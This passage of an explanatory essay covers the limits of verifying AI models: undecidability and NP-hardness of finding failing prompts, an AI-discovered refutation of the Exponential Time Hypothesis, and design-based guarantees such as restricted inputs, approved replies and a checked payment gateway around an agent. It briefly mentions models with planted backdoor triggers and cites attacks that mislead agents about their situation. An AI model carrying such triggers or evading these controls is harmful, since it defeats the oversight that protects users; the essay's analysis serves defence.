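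The result allows prompts of any length. If the developer caps prompts at 1,000 tokens, anyone can again check that a prompt fails by running the model once, provided the model's random choices are fixed and failures are easy to recognise. The problem is then no harder than an NP-complete one, though it may still be far too hard to solve in practice.

According to Großmann, Agarwal proved in 2026 that verification is undecidable for Turing-complete systems, which can run any program and have unlimited memory. This means no method can correctly determine whether each such system can fail. For any program, someone could build a system that runs it and produces a forbidden output only if the program finishes. Determining whether the system can fail would then require determining whether the program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. But a real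 chatbot has limited memory, and trying every 1,000-token prompt would, in principle, always show whether any of them causes a failure.

All these results concern the worst case in a large family of systems. Yao warns that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular model is a hard case. For example, a network whose weights are all zero belongs to the same family, and we can verify it immediately.

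The ACAS Xu networks were manageable partly because they have only five inputs. A layer of 50 ReLU units has about 10^15 conceivable combinations of on and off, but each unit switches along a flat boundary, and 50 such boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into at most about 2.4 million regions. With 50 or more inputs, all 10^15 combinations can occur.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, many researchers assumed that no algorithm for 3-SAT could be much better than trying all 2^n combinations of values for a formula's n variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, any algorithm must take at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Better algorithms could lower the exponent to a smaller fraction of n, but not to one that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

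AI models refuted the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's model found one separately. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as roughly

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)),

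where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the hypothesis is false. Both companies also produced computer-checked proofs.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) uses a small example to explain the idea behind one version of OpenAI's algorithm. Suppose there are three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. To count them without trying every setting, we want to divide the switches into groups that no rule connects, but both rules use switch 2.

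The algorithm adds a parameter, T. In the second rule, it replaces switch 2 with a blend of (1 − T) parts switch 2 and T parts switch 3. At T = 0, this is the original problem. At T = 1, the second rule uses only switch 3, so the problem splits into two parts, one with three solutions and the other with one, and the count is 3 × 1 = 3. Between these points, the count follows the straight line 5 − 2T. The algorithm can use the line's value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 to recover the answer at T = 0, which is 5. Larger problems give more complicated curves, and the algorithm has to limit the computation needed to reconstruct them.

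The discovery doesn't make any practical search faster. Even for n = 10^100, the fraction in the exponent is about 0.36, so a constant of 3 would cancel the gain. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's fastest version tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses in total, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Dias and Lima found that, for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no improvement until that total has more than a billion binary digits.

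Practical programs for such problems instead learn from each dead end which combinations to avoid, much as Reluplex does when it reaches a contradiction. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never outperform these programs.

Rewriting other problems as 3-SAT can also cancel any gain. Fortnow points out that the algorithm brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because the 3-SAT version has too many variables. The same is true of searching for a failing prompt. There are about 2^16,610 prompts of 1,000 tokens, but a 3-SAT formula describing GPT-3's response to one of them would need at least 10^15 variables, one for almost every logical step in the calculation. Even with a constant of 1, the new algorithm's limit would be at least 2^(10^14) steps, far more than trying every prompt would take.

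Whether P = NP is still an open question, so the NP-completeness results for verification have the same implications as before. But some more precise claims have lost their support. For example, Froese and colleagues had used the hypothesis to argue that deciding whether a layer of m ReLU units is injective takes time exponential in m.

A slightly weaker version may still hold. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a hypothesis from 1990, which implies that 3-SAT can't be solved in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis, and many older results carry over with a small loss in the exponent. By the same reasoning, the injectivity problem would still take more than 2^(m^0.99) steps for large m.

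A practical method for solving all NP-complete problems could find a failing prompt or show that none exists, given a model's weights, a limit on prompt length and a precise definition of failure.

### Guarantees by design

A developer who can't verify a model may be able to build a system around it that needs much less verification. Yao mentions one version of this, keeping AI systems simple enough to verify, which means giving up what a more capable system could do.

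Another option is to restrict the inputs. Suppose a benefits office replaces its chatbot's text box with 20 yes-or-no questions and fixes the model's random choices. There are 2^20, or about a million, possible inputs. At a thousand tests a second, the office could try them all in about 17 minutes. If it could judge every response correctly and found no failures, it would have proved that no failing input exists. But applicants could no longer explain anything that the questions didn't cover.

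The office could instead restrict the outputs by letting the model choose only from 50 replies that its staff have approved. No prompt could then produce bomb-making instructions, even if someone had planted a trigger in the model. But the model could still choose the wrong reply and tell an applicant who qualifies that they don't. The ACAS Xu networks have only five possible outputs, all of them sensible in some situations, but "clear of conflict" could still cause a collision at the wrong time.

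A third approach puts a small, checked program between the model and the outside world. Suppose an AI agent handles a company's payments, but every payment must go through a program that rejects transfers to unlisted accounts and any transfer that would take the day's total above £500. A reviewer can prove that the company never sends more than £500 a day through the agent by checking only the program, because its limits apply whatever the model outputs. The proof doesn't depend on the model's size, its training or the prompts it receives.

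This guarantee holds only if the agent has no other way to make payments. The company gives up legitimate payments above the limit, and the agent can still send £500 to the wrong listed supplier. Großmann cites research by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian on attacks that mislead an agent about its situation. The two researchers argue that a fixed set of rules will either let some of these attacks through or block legitimate requests.

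A program can easily check an amount or an account number, but there is no short, reliable test for whether a paragraph of chemistry would help a poisoner. A component that judged this would probably have to be another trained model, which might have failing inputs of its own.
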